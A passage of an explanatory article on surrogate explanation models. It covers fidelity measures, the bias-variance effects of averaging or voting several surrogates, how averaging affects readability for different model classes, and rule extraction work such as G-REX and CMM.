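# Ensembles of Surrogate Explanation Models: Fidelity Gained and Interpretability Lost

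## What a surrogate explanation is, and what averaging or voting can do for it

A surrogate explanation is a readable model trained to imitate a model that is too complicated to read. The complicated model, called the *target model*, may be a neural network, a forest of several hundred decision trees, or a commercial system that outsiders can use only by sending inputs and collecting outputs. The surrogate may be a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree, or a linear formula with a few terms. To build it, an analyst chooses a set of inputs (the *query sample*), runs the target model on each, and trains the surrogate on the resulting input-output pairs, treating the target model's outputs as the right answers. Anyone who wants to know how the target model behaves can then read the surrogate.

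Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave the idea a form that has changed little since. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree that classifies cases as a trained neural network does. It needs nothing from the network except its outputs, so it would work equally well on any other opaque classifier. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general task as a search through a class of readable models for the model g that minimises

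L(g, h) + λR(g)

Here h is the target model, L measures how far g departs from h, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets the weight of the complexity penalty.

An analyst who retrains a surrogate with another query sample or random seed often gets a different one. The standard statistical remedy for models that vary from run to run is to train several and combine their outputs by averaging or voting. This often works for prediction, but an explanation must also be understandable, and a reader who can follow one small tree may not be able to follow the average of ten.

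### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target model's outputs. *Accuracy* is how closely a model's outputs match the true answers. How to measure fidelity depends on what the target model returns.

For class labels, Craven and Shavlik measure the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network agree. On a heart-disease dataset, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly, the extracted tree classified 81.8% correctly, and the two agreed on 94.1%. On a dataset of DNA promoters, the tree classified 87.6% of cases correctly but agreed with the network on only 85.7%, so it matched the true labels slightly more often than it matched the network it was supposed to explain.

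For numerical outputs the usual measure is the share of the target model's variance that the surrogate reproduces. With f for the target model's output and g for the surrogate's,

R² = 1 − mean of (f − g)² / variance of f

A surrogate that copies the target model perfectly has a fidelity of 1, and one that always returns the model's mean output has a fidelity of 0. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses this measure to show that a surrogate can have high fidelity and still predict less accurately than a simple model fitted to the data. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a neural network explained 87% of the variance in the true costs. A linear surrogate fitted to the network had a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67% of that variance, while a linear formula fitted directly to the data explained 78%. Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80%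 of the income range. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth of districts. Its prediction error was clearly larger than the network's in the middle range but smaller in the richest districts, so fidelity did not indicate which model predicted better.

Probabilities are an intermediate case between labels and unrestricted numbers. For them, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures fidelity as the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and target's probabilities. This keeps information that labels discard, because target probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label. Burger's experiments also show that a fidelity score depends on the distribution of inputs used to measure it. He fitted simple logistic surrogates around each of 50 points near a small network's decision boundary. The mean squared difference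 was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood of each point, but 0.1094, about twice as large, close to the point itself. The larger error had little effect on the overall figure because only 4.3% of the evaluation inputs were that close.

Some surrogates imitate a network's internal activations (the numbers its internal units produce for a given input) instead of its output. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite these activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Fidelity then means how close the rebuilt activation vector is to the original, typically measured by squared error. A stricter test is to put the rebuilt vector back into the network and measure how much the final output changes.

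### Why repeated runs give different surrogates

*Sampling variation* means the differences between surrogates of one target model that come only from the query sample, the random seed or the initial weights. Two random draws of inputs capture different parts of the target model's behaviour, so surrogates fitted to them can differ. If the surrogate is a small neural network, its random initial weights and the order of the training examples also affect the trained model. Rule sets and formulas often come from a randomised search, such as an evolutionary algorithm, and two searches can produce different results.

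Near-ties between candidate rules also turn tiny differences in the data into large differences in the explanation. Suppose a target model takes one number between 0 and 1 and returns 0 on the first third of the range, 0.5 on the middle third and 1 on the last. The surrogate is a tree with one split and two leaves. A split at 1/3, with outputs 0 and 0.75, and a split at 2/3, with outputs 0.25 and 1, each leave a mean squared error of 0.0417, and no other two-leaf tree does as well. Random variation in the query sample determines which split a run reports, so half of all runs report a threshold at 1/3 and the other half a threshold at 2/3.

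Leo Breiman, who introduced bagging (training models on random resamples of the data and combining them) and random forests, called a learning method unstable if small changes in its training set can produce very different models. Domingos (1997), in *Why Does Bagging Work?*, repeats Breiman's classification of decision trees and neural networks as unstable and nearest-neighbour methods as stable. Decision trees are also among the most popular surrogates. Breiman also named the wider phenomenon, the Rashomon effect, which Vidal and Ferry describe as the fact that many models can reach nearly the same performance on a task while relying on different input variables.

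*Stability* is how similar the explanations from repeated runs are, and researchers measure it in different ways. For linear surrogates, Burger measures the distance between the coefficient vectors of two runs and checks whether the variable with the largest coefficient stays the same. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) distinguishes stability, which it treats as robustness to randomness, from what it calls regularity, which is whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

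Stability and fidelity can vary independently. Burger trained random forests on US census records, picked 250 people, and fitted a local linear surrogate over six input variables around each. He then drew a second neighbourhood of 1,500 records from the same local pool and fitted again. The mean squared error against the forest was 0.00642 both times, but the top-ranked variable changed in 8% of cases. Shuffling all six columns of the neighbourhood independently, which breaks the relations between variables, changed the top variable in 20.4% of cases but raised the error only to 0.00656. This can happen when two input variables x₁ and x₂ nearly always take the same value. The formulas 2x₁ and 2x₂ then return almost the same outputs, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them.

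Surrogate explanations can differ because of sampling variation or because the question has changed, and the two can look similar. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted 500 local surrogates on fresh draws at each of many neighbourhood sizes. The spread among the 500 at one size is sampling variation. As the neighbourhood grew, one coefficient also went from negative to positive on average, because the target model behaves differently over a wider region. Averaging over draws should not remove that shift.

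### What a larger query sample can remove

Ordinary machine learning uses a fixed set of examples whose labels contain errors. In surrogate training, an analyst can label new examples by running the target model as often as the budget allows, and most target models always return the same output for the same input. A language model that samples its answers at random is an exception. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples left at each level of the tree, so it chooses the lower splits badly. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and running the network on them, so that it always has at least 1,000 cases before it picks a split.

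Drawing more queries can therefore reduce variation that comes from the query sample, without an ensemble. For a linear formula fitted by least squares, the variance of the coefficients is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries. Ten formulas fitted on 1,000 fresh queries each and then averaged have about the same variance as one formula fitted on all 10,000. A larger sample can also settle a near-tie if one candidate is truly slightly better, although the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. An exact tie, like the one between the thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3, persists at any sample size.

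Even with unlimited training data, a small neural network can reach different solutions from different initial weights. The same is true of a randomised search that stops before it has looked everywhere. More queries describe the target model better, but they don't reduce the variation from these sources.

Querying the target model also requires inputs, and generated inputs can be impossible. Burger generated variants of census records by adding random noise to five numerical variables. About 73% of the variants broke a physical constraint, mostly by giving someone a negative capital gain or loss. Preserving the correlations between the variables did not help (73.2% against 72.9%). Resampling real records broke no constraint, but the supply of real records is finite. A surrogate trained on many impossible records may be very stable and faithful to the target model on inputs that don't matter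 in practice.

### The error of an average

Suppose now that an analyst trains M surrogates and averages their outputs. Take a single input, and let f be the target model's output there and g₁, …, g_M the surrogates' outputs. One procedure produced all the surrogates with different random choices, so each output has the same expected value μ and the same variance v around it, and any two of them have the same correlation r. Write ḡ for the average. Its error splits into a fixed part and a random part:

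ḡ − f = (μ − f) + (1/M) × sum of (gᵢ − μ)

The square of the fixed part is the squared bias, b². The random part has mean zero, so when one squares the whole and takes expectations the cross term vanishes. What remains is the variance of an average. It contains M terms equal to v and M(M − 1) terms equal to rv, all divided by M²:

(1/M²) × [Mv + M(M − 1)rv] = rv + (1 − r)v/M

So the expected squared error of the average is

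b² + rv + (1 − r)v/M

Ueda and Nakano published this decomposition in 1996. *DICE* (2021), a paper on making the members of neural network ensembles differ, states it with an explicit covariance term. Substituting rv for the covariance gives the line above.

With b² = 0.02, v = 0.03 and r = 0.4, one surrogate has an expected error of 0.050. Three have 0.038, ten have 0.0338, and adding more never brings the error below 0.032. Most of the gain comes from the first few surrogates, and the remaining error is the bias term plus the correlated part of the variance.

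Because the target model is fixed, surrogates that share no random ingredient are independent, and their correlation r is zero. If they do share one, usually the query sample, r is positive, and rv is the variance that the shared ingredient causes. If the ten surrogates in the example used the same query sample and differed only in their initial weights, the sample would account for 0.012 of the variance and the weights for the other 0.018. Training one surrogate on an unlimited sample would give an error of 0.038, provided the bias and the effect of the weights stayed the same. Averaging ten such surrogates would reduce the error to 0.0218, nearly all of it bias. Bagging is an odd choice here because it draws every resample from one original sample, so the surrogates still share an ingredient. When the target model is easy to query, an analyst can give each surrogate a fresh sample instead.

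Averaging does not change the bias when an ensemble's members all come from one family of models and differ only through randomness in the data or initial weights. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove this in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. An ensemble that mixes families can have a lower bias than its members have on average. When Wood and colleagues bagged regression trees of depth 8 on the California housing data, the average bias and variance of the individual trees stayed flat as the ensemble grew, and all the improvement came from the trees' disagreement with one another.

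If averaging removes variance and leaves bias, the best members are models with low bias and high variance. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved the simple case of an ensemble of linear models exactly and found that large ensembles do best with members that overfit their training data. Among surrogates, such members tend to be deeper trees and longer formulas. An analyst who optimises an ensemble of surrogates for fidelity will therefore tend to make each member harder to read, as well as adding more members.

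### An average is never worse than its members are on average

The formula above concerns expectations over random runs. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a result that needs no probability at all. For any set of outputs at any single input,

(ḡ − f)² = mean of (gᵢ − f)² − mean of (gᵢ − ḡ)²

This follows from writing gᵢ − f as (gᵢ − ḡ) + (ḡ − f), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term drops out because the deviations from ḡ sum to zero. The squared error of the average therefore equals the members' average squared error minus their spread around ḡ, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. Because the spread is never negative, the average's squared error is no larger than the mean of its members' squared errors, and it is strictly smaller wherever they disagree.

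Averaging surrogates can give a lower error than the members' mean error but a higher error than the best member's. Suppose the target model returns 0.6 and three surrogates return 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0, 0.01 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.0167. Their average output, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.01, which is the mean error minus the surrogates' spread of 0.0067. The first surrogate has no error.

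The identity suits surrogates unusually well because Krogh and Vedelsby assume a target function without noise. A deterministic target model satisfies this assumption exactly, while most applications of machine learning can only approximate it. Krogh and Vedelsby also note that the result extends to several outputs, so it covers activation vectors too.

The spread can be computed without running the target model, which helps if queries cost money. But a small spread is poor evidence of fidelity, because members with the same bias agree even where they are wrong. A large spread is more informative, because the members' mean error at an input can never be smaller than their spread there. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training data. They trained five networks on a simple step-shaped function and repeatedly added the input on which the networks disagreed most, out of 800 random candidates.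 The resulting error was significantly lower than with randomly chosen inputs. An analyst could do the same with surrogates by querying the target model where several of them disagree, then training a single surrogate on the result and discarding the ensemble, so that the reader gets one explanation.

### Voting has no such guarantee

Labels cannot be averaged, so surrogates that return labels have to vote. The classical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem: if jurors decide independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict.

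Three surrogates with two possible labels might each agree with the target model on 80% of inputs. If their errors are independent, the majority vote agrees with the target model on 89.6% of inputs, because all three surrogates agree with it on 51.2% (0.8³) and exactly two do on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three err on the same inputs, the vote stays at 80%. The vote can also fall below 80%, for example if each pair of surrogates errs together on a separate tenth of the inputs and nowhere else. Each surrogate is in two pairs, so it still agrees with the target model on 80% of inputs, but the majority is wrong on three tenths of them and the vote agrees on only 70%.

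If three surrogates each agree with the target model just 40% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote agrees only 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2% of the time. Agreement this low is quite common within a single class, although it seems unlikely overall when there are two labels, since flipping the surrogate's answers would raise it to 60%. For example, a rule set can imitate a target model well overall while catching only 40% of the cases that the target model puts in a rare class, and a vote over several such rule sets catches even fewer. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) derives a matching threshold for two equally common classes, which requires the members, on average, to recognise at least half of the positive cases and raise false alarms on at most half of the negative ones.

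*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a majority vote can have up to twice the average error of its members. In its simplest example, slightly under half of the classifiers are perfect and the rest are always wrong, so the average error is just over one half and the vote is always wrong. The paper then defines a condition, called competence, that rules out such cases. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on a given input. The ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and 1/2, t ≤ W < 1/2 occurs at least as often as 1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t. Roughly, narrowly correct votes must be at least as common as equally narrow wrong ones. A competent ensemble never does worse than its members do on average. The three surrogates whose vote fell to 70% are not competent, because their vote is wrong by two to one on 30% of inputs and never right by two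 to one.

Theisen and colleagues found that the condition held for nearly all the image, text and tabular tasks they tried, with slight violations on two small text datasets. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) shows that exact ties can break the condition in a finite ensemble, but that a weaker version suffices if the ensemble has a fixed rule for ties. So the pathological cases seem to be uncommon. For surrogates, an analyst can check the condition on as many inputs as desired, because the right label is whatever the target model returns.

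The gain from voting is also limited. Theisen and colleagues prove that the share of error voting removes cannot exceed the members' disagreement rate divided by their average error rate. If surrogates differ from the target model on 20% of inputs and from one another on 2%, voting can remove at most a tenth of the error, raising fidelity from 80% to at most 82%.

When surrogates return probabilities, averaging them is safer than voting. The Krogh–Vedelsby identity then applies to the squared difference between probabilities. Wood and colleagues show that the averaged probabilities also never have a higher cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers are trained on, than the members have on average. Neither result applies to the label obtained by rounding the averaged probability.

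### Closure under averaging

Whether people can still read the combined model depends on the class of models being combined. A class is *closed under averaging* if the average of any of its members is also in the class. Linear formulas over a fixed set of input variables are closed under averaging. For example, the average of 2 × age + 1 × income and 4 × age + 3 × income is 3 × age + 2 × income. This formula is as short as the originals, and a reader can understand it without knowing that it came from an ensemble.

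Averaging linear surrogates limits fidelity, because the average is itself a linear formula and cannot be closer to the target model than the best linear formula is. If the individual formulas scatter around the best one, their average may well be closer to the target than each of them, but a single fit on a larger query sample would have achieved the same. In one of Eshbaugh's tests, the linear surrogate for a network that had learned the curve x·sin x had an R² of −0.01, and averaging a thousand such surrogates would leave R² about the same.

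If a class is not closed, an average can have a lower error than the best member. The two trees from the earlier example, split at 1/3 and 2/3, each have an error of 0.0417, the lowest possible with two leaves. Their average returns 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875 on the three thirds of the range, so it is not a two-leaf tree, and its error is 0.0104, a quarter of theirs. In the formula, b² cannot fall below the error of the best member if the class is closed, because the expected output μ is then also a member. With trees, μ can lie outside the class and closer to the target model than any member.

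The average of several additive models is also an additive model, just as the average of linear formulas is a linear formula. An additive model gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the curves, so averaging the models averages the curves for each variable. The class is closed under averaging if the curves can take any shape, or if they bend only at points fixed in advance. It is not closed if each model has a limited number of bends at points fitted separately, because the average combines the bends of all the models and can exceed the limit.

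Logistic formulas turn a linear score into a probability. Averaging their coefficients is the same as averaging their log-odds and gives another logistic formula, but averaging their probabilities generally does not. The results can also differ. In an example from Wood and colleagues, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 average to 0.835 directly and to about 0.896 through log-odds. They also prove a version of the Krogh–Vedelsby identity for the log-odds average, with cross-entropy in place of squared error. Averaging logistic surrogates by their coefficients therefore keeps the readable form and guarantees a cross-entropy no higher than the surrogates' average.

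Averaging sparse linear formulas keeps them linear but can make them harder to read. To keep a formula short, the analyst caps the number of variables it may use. Vidal and Ferry treat such a cap as a constraint on training and note that p candidate variables have 2^p possible subsets, many of which may do almost equally well. Ten formulas with five variables each can use fifty different variables between them. Each coefficient in their average still has the same meaning, but the average exceeds the cap that made the formulas readable. Dropping the smallest coefficients brings it back under the cap but loses some of the fidelity.

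Trees and rule lists lose more. Domingos describes how to turn a vote of several trees into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then labeling each final leaf with the winner of the vote. The single tree matches the vote exactly, but its size grows exponentially with the number of trees. Three trees of 8 leaves give up to 512 leaves, and ten give up to about a billion. Many of those leaves cover no possible input, so a much smaller equivalent tree may exist, but Vidal and Ferry report that finding the smallest one is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case). Rule lists, in which the first matching rule decides, also grow when combined. Two lists of 10 rules can produce up to 100 rules, because each rule in one list is paired with each rule in the other.

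| Class of surrogate | Closed under averaging? | What M surrogates become when averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula over fixed input variables | Yes | One formula of the same length |
| Additive model with free curves or fixed bends | Yes | One curve per input variable |
| Logistic formula | For log-odds, not for probabilities | One formula of the same length, if one averages log-odds |
| Linear formula with at most k variables | No | One formula with up to M × k variables |
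| Tree with at most L leaves | No | One tree with up to L^M leaves |
| Rule list with at most k rules | No | One list with up to k^M rules |

### Complexity against fidelity

The loss of readable form is one instance of a trade-off in all work on surrogates. A larger surrogate can follow the target model more closely, but a smaller one is easier to read. TREPAN lets the analyst limit the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 internal nodes. On a dataset of protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes and agreed with the network on 92.4% of cases. Trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data averaged 155 nodes and were slightly less accurate.

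Poyiadzi and colleagues add a third quantity, coverage, which is the size of the region the surrogate has to describe. A curved boundary is nearly straight up close, so a simple formula can be faithful in a small neighbourhood even if it would fail over the whole range. However, the reader then learns about less of the target model. LIME, the best-known method of local linear explanation, trades coverage for simplicity and fidelity in this way.

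Averaging surrogates from an open class raises fidelity by adding complexity, but an analyst can also make a single surrogate more complex. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replaced linear local surrogates with curved ones and drew the query sample directly from the desired neighbourhood instead of reweighting a broader sample. Error against the target model fell by 32% on average relative to earlier local methods. Averaging should get credit only if the ensemble beats a single surrogate of the same total size, and in the two-leaf example it does not. The average of the two trees has thresholds at both 1/3 and 2/3, so written out as one tree it has three leaves and an error of 0.0104, while a three-leaf tree trained directly on the target model has no error.

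## Rule sets evolved many times from the same neural network

In the 2000s a group at the Swedish universities of Borås and Skövde built G-REX (Genetic Rule EXtraction), a rule extractor. Its search for short rules is partly random, so two runs on the same neural network can produce different rules. Other researchers saw this as the main drawback of such extractors. In 2007 the group argued that the variation could be an advantage, and used a set of differing trees to estimate probabilities.

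### How G-REX evolves a rule

Ulf Johansson, Rikard König and Lars Niklasson introduced G-REX in 2003. It uses genetic programming, a search method that breeds small programs from one another and favours those that score best. Like TREPAN, it needs only the target model's outputs.

The analyst first chooses the parts from which G-REX may build a rule. For a decision tree, these are the word "if", comparison signs, input variables, constants and class labels. G-REX then creates a population of random trees and scores each one on the query sample. Trees with high scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Crossover swaps randomly chosen branches between two parents, and mutation randomly changes part of one tree. After a fixed number of generations, G-REX returns the tree with the highest score. In *Using Genetic Programming to Increase Rule Quality*, König, Johansson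 and Niklasson (2008) used a population of 1,000 trees, 100 generations, a crossover probability of 0.8 and a mutation probability of 0.001.

The score, called fitness, rewards agreement with the target model and penalises length:

fitness = 100 × (share of cases on which tree and target model agree) − p × length

Length is the number of elements in the tree, and König and colleagues set p to 0.05. A tree with one split has six elements (an "if", a comparison sign, a variable, a constant and two leaves), so it loses 0.3 points. Each further split replaces one leaf with six elements and subtracts another 0.25 points, so it improves the score only if it raises agreement by more than 0.25 percentage points. In the 2008 experiments, G-REX learned from the true labels instead of a network's outputs, so "agreement" meant accuracy, but the search was otherwise the same.

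The rules can be very short. In *The Truth is in There*, Johansson, König and Niklasson predicted how well people would remember four makes of car from what each make spent on advertising. Their target model averaged eleven small neural networks to predict, four weeks ahead, whether a week would be a "good week", roughly one in the top third. One rule G-REX extracted for Ford predicts a good week if television spending is "rather high" and the previous effect is "very high". In his doctoral thesis, *Obtaining Accurate and Comprehensible Data Mining Models* (2007), Johansson reports that G-REX's rules were significantly more accurate and more compact than those of two standard tree learners and several well-known rule extractors.

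### Why two runs end in different rules

Suppose a neural network approves a loan whenever an applicant has at least two of three advantages: high income, high savings and low debt. All eight combinations are equally common. A decision tree needs five splits to reproduce this network exactly, but an analyst wants at most three.

The best trees of that size agree with the network on seven of the eight combinations, and six different rules do this. Three require one particular advantage and at least one of the other two. For example, "high income, and also high savings or low debt" errs only on applicants with high savings, low debt and a low income. The other three require either one particular advantage or both of the others. For example, "high income, or both high savings and low debt" errs only on applicants whose sole advantage is a high income.

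Written as a tree, each of the six rules has 16 elements and a fitness of 87.5 − 0.8 = 86.7. Chance determines which rule a run finds first and which spreads through the population, so one run may report a rule that starts from income and the next may report one that starts from debt. A larger query sample would not break the tie, because it is exact.

Exact ties are probably rare in real data, but an evolutionary search can also stop before it finds the best rule. In *Increasing Rule Extraction Accuracy by Post-Processing GP Trees*, Johansson, König and colleagues (2008) took trees that genetic programming had extracted from neural network ensembles, tried every possible constant at each split, and kept the best. This raised test accuracy on a large majority of 22 datasets, and the gain was statistically significant in two of three set-ups. The original runs had apparently not found the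 best values for many thresholds. However, some of the gain may have come from a change of objective, if the adjustment optimized accuracy on the true labels while the extraction had optimized fidelity.

Researchers also use different definitions of a consistent extractor. Under the criterion that the Swedish group criticised, an extractor must produce similar rules on every run. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* requires only that the rule sets from different training sessions put the same cases in the same classes. In the loan example, a tree that checks income, then savings, then debt can classify every applicant the same way as one that checks income, then debt, then savings. The two trees look different to a reader, but the second adds no new information to a vote.

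Users of G-REX may not have seen this variation. In the 2008 experiments, König and colleagues ran it ten times on each training set and kept only the fittest rule.

### Several rule sets of similar accuracy

In *Inconsistency - Friend or Foe*, Johansson, König and Niklasson (2007) used public datasets and target models that were each an ensemble of neural networks. In their first experiment, they extracted rules repeatedly from the same target model and normally obtained several different rule sets, all with high and similar accuracy. They concluded that researchers overvalue consistency, since their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these rule sets over the others.

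The score in that finding is accuracy, which only loosely constrains fidelity. With two classes, a rule set and a network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the network is right on 85% of cases and the rule set on 80%, they may agree on anywhere from 65% to 95% of cases. Two rule sets that are each 80% accurate may classify every case alike or disagree on as many as 40% of cases.

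The advertising study illustrates the difference between accuracy and fidelity. For one of the two measures of how well people remembered Hyundai, the averaged networks classified 74% of test weeks correctly and the rule extracted from them classified 94% correctly. The rule must therefore have disagreed with the networks in at least 20% of weeks, so its fidelity was at most 80%. For Volvo on the same measure, the networks and the rule both scored 92%, which is compatible with any fidelity from 84% to 100%. Johansson and colleagues nevertheless point to the similar performance of rules and networks when they assess fidelity.

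Their results do suggest that the rules followed their target models to some extent, because the rules' accuracy varied with the targets' accuracy. The rules G-REX extracted from the networks averaged 85% on that measure, close to the networks' 82%. Those it extracted from a set of boosted decision trees averaged 68%, close to the trees' 67%. Measuring how closely each rule followed its target would still require counting the cases on which the two agree.

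Later work by the group supports the finding that good alternatives are common. In *Finding the tree in the Forest*, König, Johansson and Niklasson (2010) report experiments on 19 datasets, where a single dataset often had dozens of alternative decision trees with comparable accuracy and complexity. When there were too many for a person to examine, their method grouped similar trees and chose a representative from each group.

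### Probabilities from trees that disagree

In the second experiment of 2007, Johansson and colleagues used an ensemble of extracted trees to estimate probabilities. They stress that the approach works only because the extractor is inconsistent.

In the loan example, suppose an analyst runs the extractor many times, each of the six rules turns up equally often, and the estimate is the share of rules that approve an applicant.

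| Advantages the applicant has | Network's decision | Share of rules that approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reject | 0 |
| One | Reject | 1/6 |
| Two | Approve | 5/6 |
| Three | Approve | 1 |

If every run returned the same rule, the share of yes votes would always be 0 or 1. Because the runs return different rules, the share can fall in between, which separates borderline cases from clear ones even though each rule returns only a yes or a no. Each rule matches the network on seven of the eight combinations, but the majority vote matches it on all eight because the six rules err on different combinations. However, the six rules are trees with 18 splits in total, and a single tree with five splits would match the network just as well.

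The share of 5/6 describes the extractor's runs and need not equal the probability that an applicant will repay. If the analyst allowed five splits, every run could reproduce the network exactly. The share for applicants with two advantages would then rise from 5/6 to 1, although neither the applicants nor the network had changed. An analyst who wants to use such shares as probabilities has to compare them with real outcomes. Measuring fidelity requires a separate comparison with the probabilities that the target model returns.

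The disagreement can still be a useful warning. *Predictive Techniques and Methods for Decision Support*, a thesis on prediction from poor data, notes that diversity within an ensemble can indicate how uncertain each prediction is. It also notes that ensembles are a disadvantage when people have to analyse and adjust predictions by hand, because they need models they can understand.

### What one tree can do instead

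A single tree can give probabilities too, but only coarse ones. G-REX records the number of training cases that reach each leaf, N, and the number of those that belong to the leaf's class, k. The Laplace estimate of that class's probability is (k + 1)/(N + C), where C is the number of classes. With two classes, a leaf where 8 of the 15 cases belong to its class gets 9/17, or about 0.53. The correction pulls estimates from small leaves towards an even split between the classes. Every case that reaches the same leaf gets the same probability, so a tree with three leaves can return at most three different values. An ensemble can return many more, because its trees divide the cases in different ways.

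König and colleagues measured how much complexity finer probabilities add to a single tree. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. They evolved trees for three goals on 13 datasets and counted the average number of conditions checked to classify a case.

| Goal of the search, besides few or short rules | Accuracy | AUC | Conditions per case |
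|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with a penalty on length | 0.811 | 0.815 | 5.02 |
| Accuracy, with a penalty on conditions per case | 0.801 | 0.758 | 1.86 |
| AUC, with a penalty on length | 0.793 | 0.838 | 6.86 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the differences in AUC and in conditions per case were. König and colleagues suggest that good probability estimates require more complex rules. The accuracy and AUC scores compare the trees' predictions with the true labels, so they don't measure fidelity.

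The additional trees that give an ensemble its finer probabilities also make it harder to understand. With ten trees like those in the first row, tracing one decision means checking about 50 conditions, many of which may test the same variable against slightly different thresholds. To understand the whole ensemble, the reader must also work out how the ten trees combine on every kind of case. Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, had already questioned whether people can understand even one very bushy tree, and argued that any rule extractor should produce compact results. A vote over ten trees is compact only if each tree is judged separately.

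Three years after the ensemble experiment, the group improved the probabilities of a single extracted tree. Many target models return a probability, but extractors that count matching labels ignore it. Johansson, König and Niklasson (2010), in *Genetic rule extraction optimizing brier score*, changed the fitness function to minimise the squared difference between the tree's probabilities and the target model's. On 26 datasets, this gave considerably higher accuracy and significantly better AUC than the same extractor when it maximised matching labels. The trees were also normally less complex, which surprised the researchers because better performance usually requires larger trees. This is probably because a probability gives the search more information about the target model than a label does, which makes a good tree easier to find.

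That result weakens the case for an ensemble when the target model returns probabilities. An ensemble is more clearly useful when the model returns only labels, as some commercial systems do, because a single tree then has no probabilities to imitate.

### Later tests measured accuracy

Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2009) continued the group's work in *Using genetic programming to obtain implicit diversity*, which compared ensembles of evolved trees with bagged decision trees on 25 datasets. The evolved ensembles were significantly more accurate because their members were more accurate on average and more diverse. Bagging tends to weaken individual trees because each is trained on only part of the data, whereas genetic programming produces different trees even when it trains every tree on all the data. The experiment tested prediction of the true labels, so it does not establish that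 a vote over extracted trees matches a neural network more closely than a single extracted tree does.

In *Using Imaginary Ensembles to Select GP Classifiers* (2010), Johansson, König and colleagues evolved several trees and kept only the one that agreed most with their joint vote. The user gets one readable tree, and the ensemble is "imaginary" because nobody has to read it. The reported gains were again in accuracy.

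No later study appears to have repeated the 2007 experiments with fidelity as the score. The test would be simple and need no true labels. An analyst could extract twenty trees from one network, run the network on fresh inputs, and measure how often it agrees with the average tree, the best tree and the vote of all twenty. The comparison should also include a single tree as large as the twenty combined.

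More recent work on rule extraction attaches probabilities to single explanations. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) extract one tree and give each leaf a calibrated interval for the probability that its prediction matches the target model's, so the reader learns where the explanation is faithful. Obregon (2026) extracts one rule set from a forest or boosted ensemble and estimates probabilities during extraction. In a controlled experiment, these probabilities were competitive with those of an earlier extractor after temperature scaling, a standard correction for over- or underconfident probabilities, although further calibration could improve them.

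## Compressing a vote of many rule sets or trees into one

A vote over many rule sets gives one label for every input, just as a neural network does. An analyst can therefore treat the vote as the target model and extract a single readable model from it. The G-REX group did something similar by keeping the evolved tree that agreed most with the vote. Other researchers build a new tree or rule set from the vote.

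Most of this work concerns ensembles built to predict. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, presented bagging as a way to improve predictions, and the members of such an ensemble learn from true labels instead of imitating another model. The published results therefore mostly report the compressed model's accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of fidelity.

### CMM runs the rule learner once more

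Pedro Domingos called his method CMM, for Combined Multiple Models. He tested it with C4.5RULES, a standard program that learns a decision tree and turns it into if-then rules. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random resamples of the training data and run the rule learner on each.
2. Generate a large number of artificial inputs.
3. Label each artificial input by the vote of the rule sets.
4. Add the original training examples, with their true labels, and run the same rule learner once more on everything.

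The reader gets only the rule set from the last step. Domingos (1998) tested CMM on 26 benchmark datasets, where it kept on average 60% of the accuracy that bagging gained over a single run. For example, if a single run were 80% accurate and bagging 85%, keeping 60% of the gain would give 83%. Bagging had a lower error than a single run on 22 of the datasets, and on 18 of those 22 the compressed rule set did too.

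The compressed rule sets were longer than the rule set from a single run on every dataset, typically 2 to 6 times as long. Domingos measured length by counting all conditions and conclusions, so a rule with two conditions has a length of three. A vote of 25 rule sets is roughly 25 times as long as one of them, so CMM removes most of the added length. Still, a reader who can follow 10 rules may struggle with 40.

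The number of artificial examples controls this trade-off. A rule learner adds a condition only when enough examples support it, so a larger artificial sample lets it follow the vote's boundaries in more detail. Domingos varied the sample size and the amount of pruning, and found that error tended to fall as the rule sets grew. He concluded that bagging works at least partly by correcting the learner's too strong preference for simple models. If so, some of the accuracy gained by voting depends on the extra complexity, and no compression method can keep all of it in a rule set as short as the original.

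### An independent test found a smaller gain

Gurrutxaga, Pérez and colleagues (2007), in *CTC*, tested CMM with C4.5 decision trees on 11 datasets to compare it with their own method. They generated at least 1,000 artificial examples, the number Domingos had used, and more for large datasets, with an equal share from each tree in the ensemble.

| Method | Average error | Average number of splits | Splits shared by two runs |
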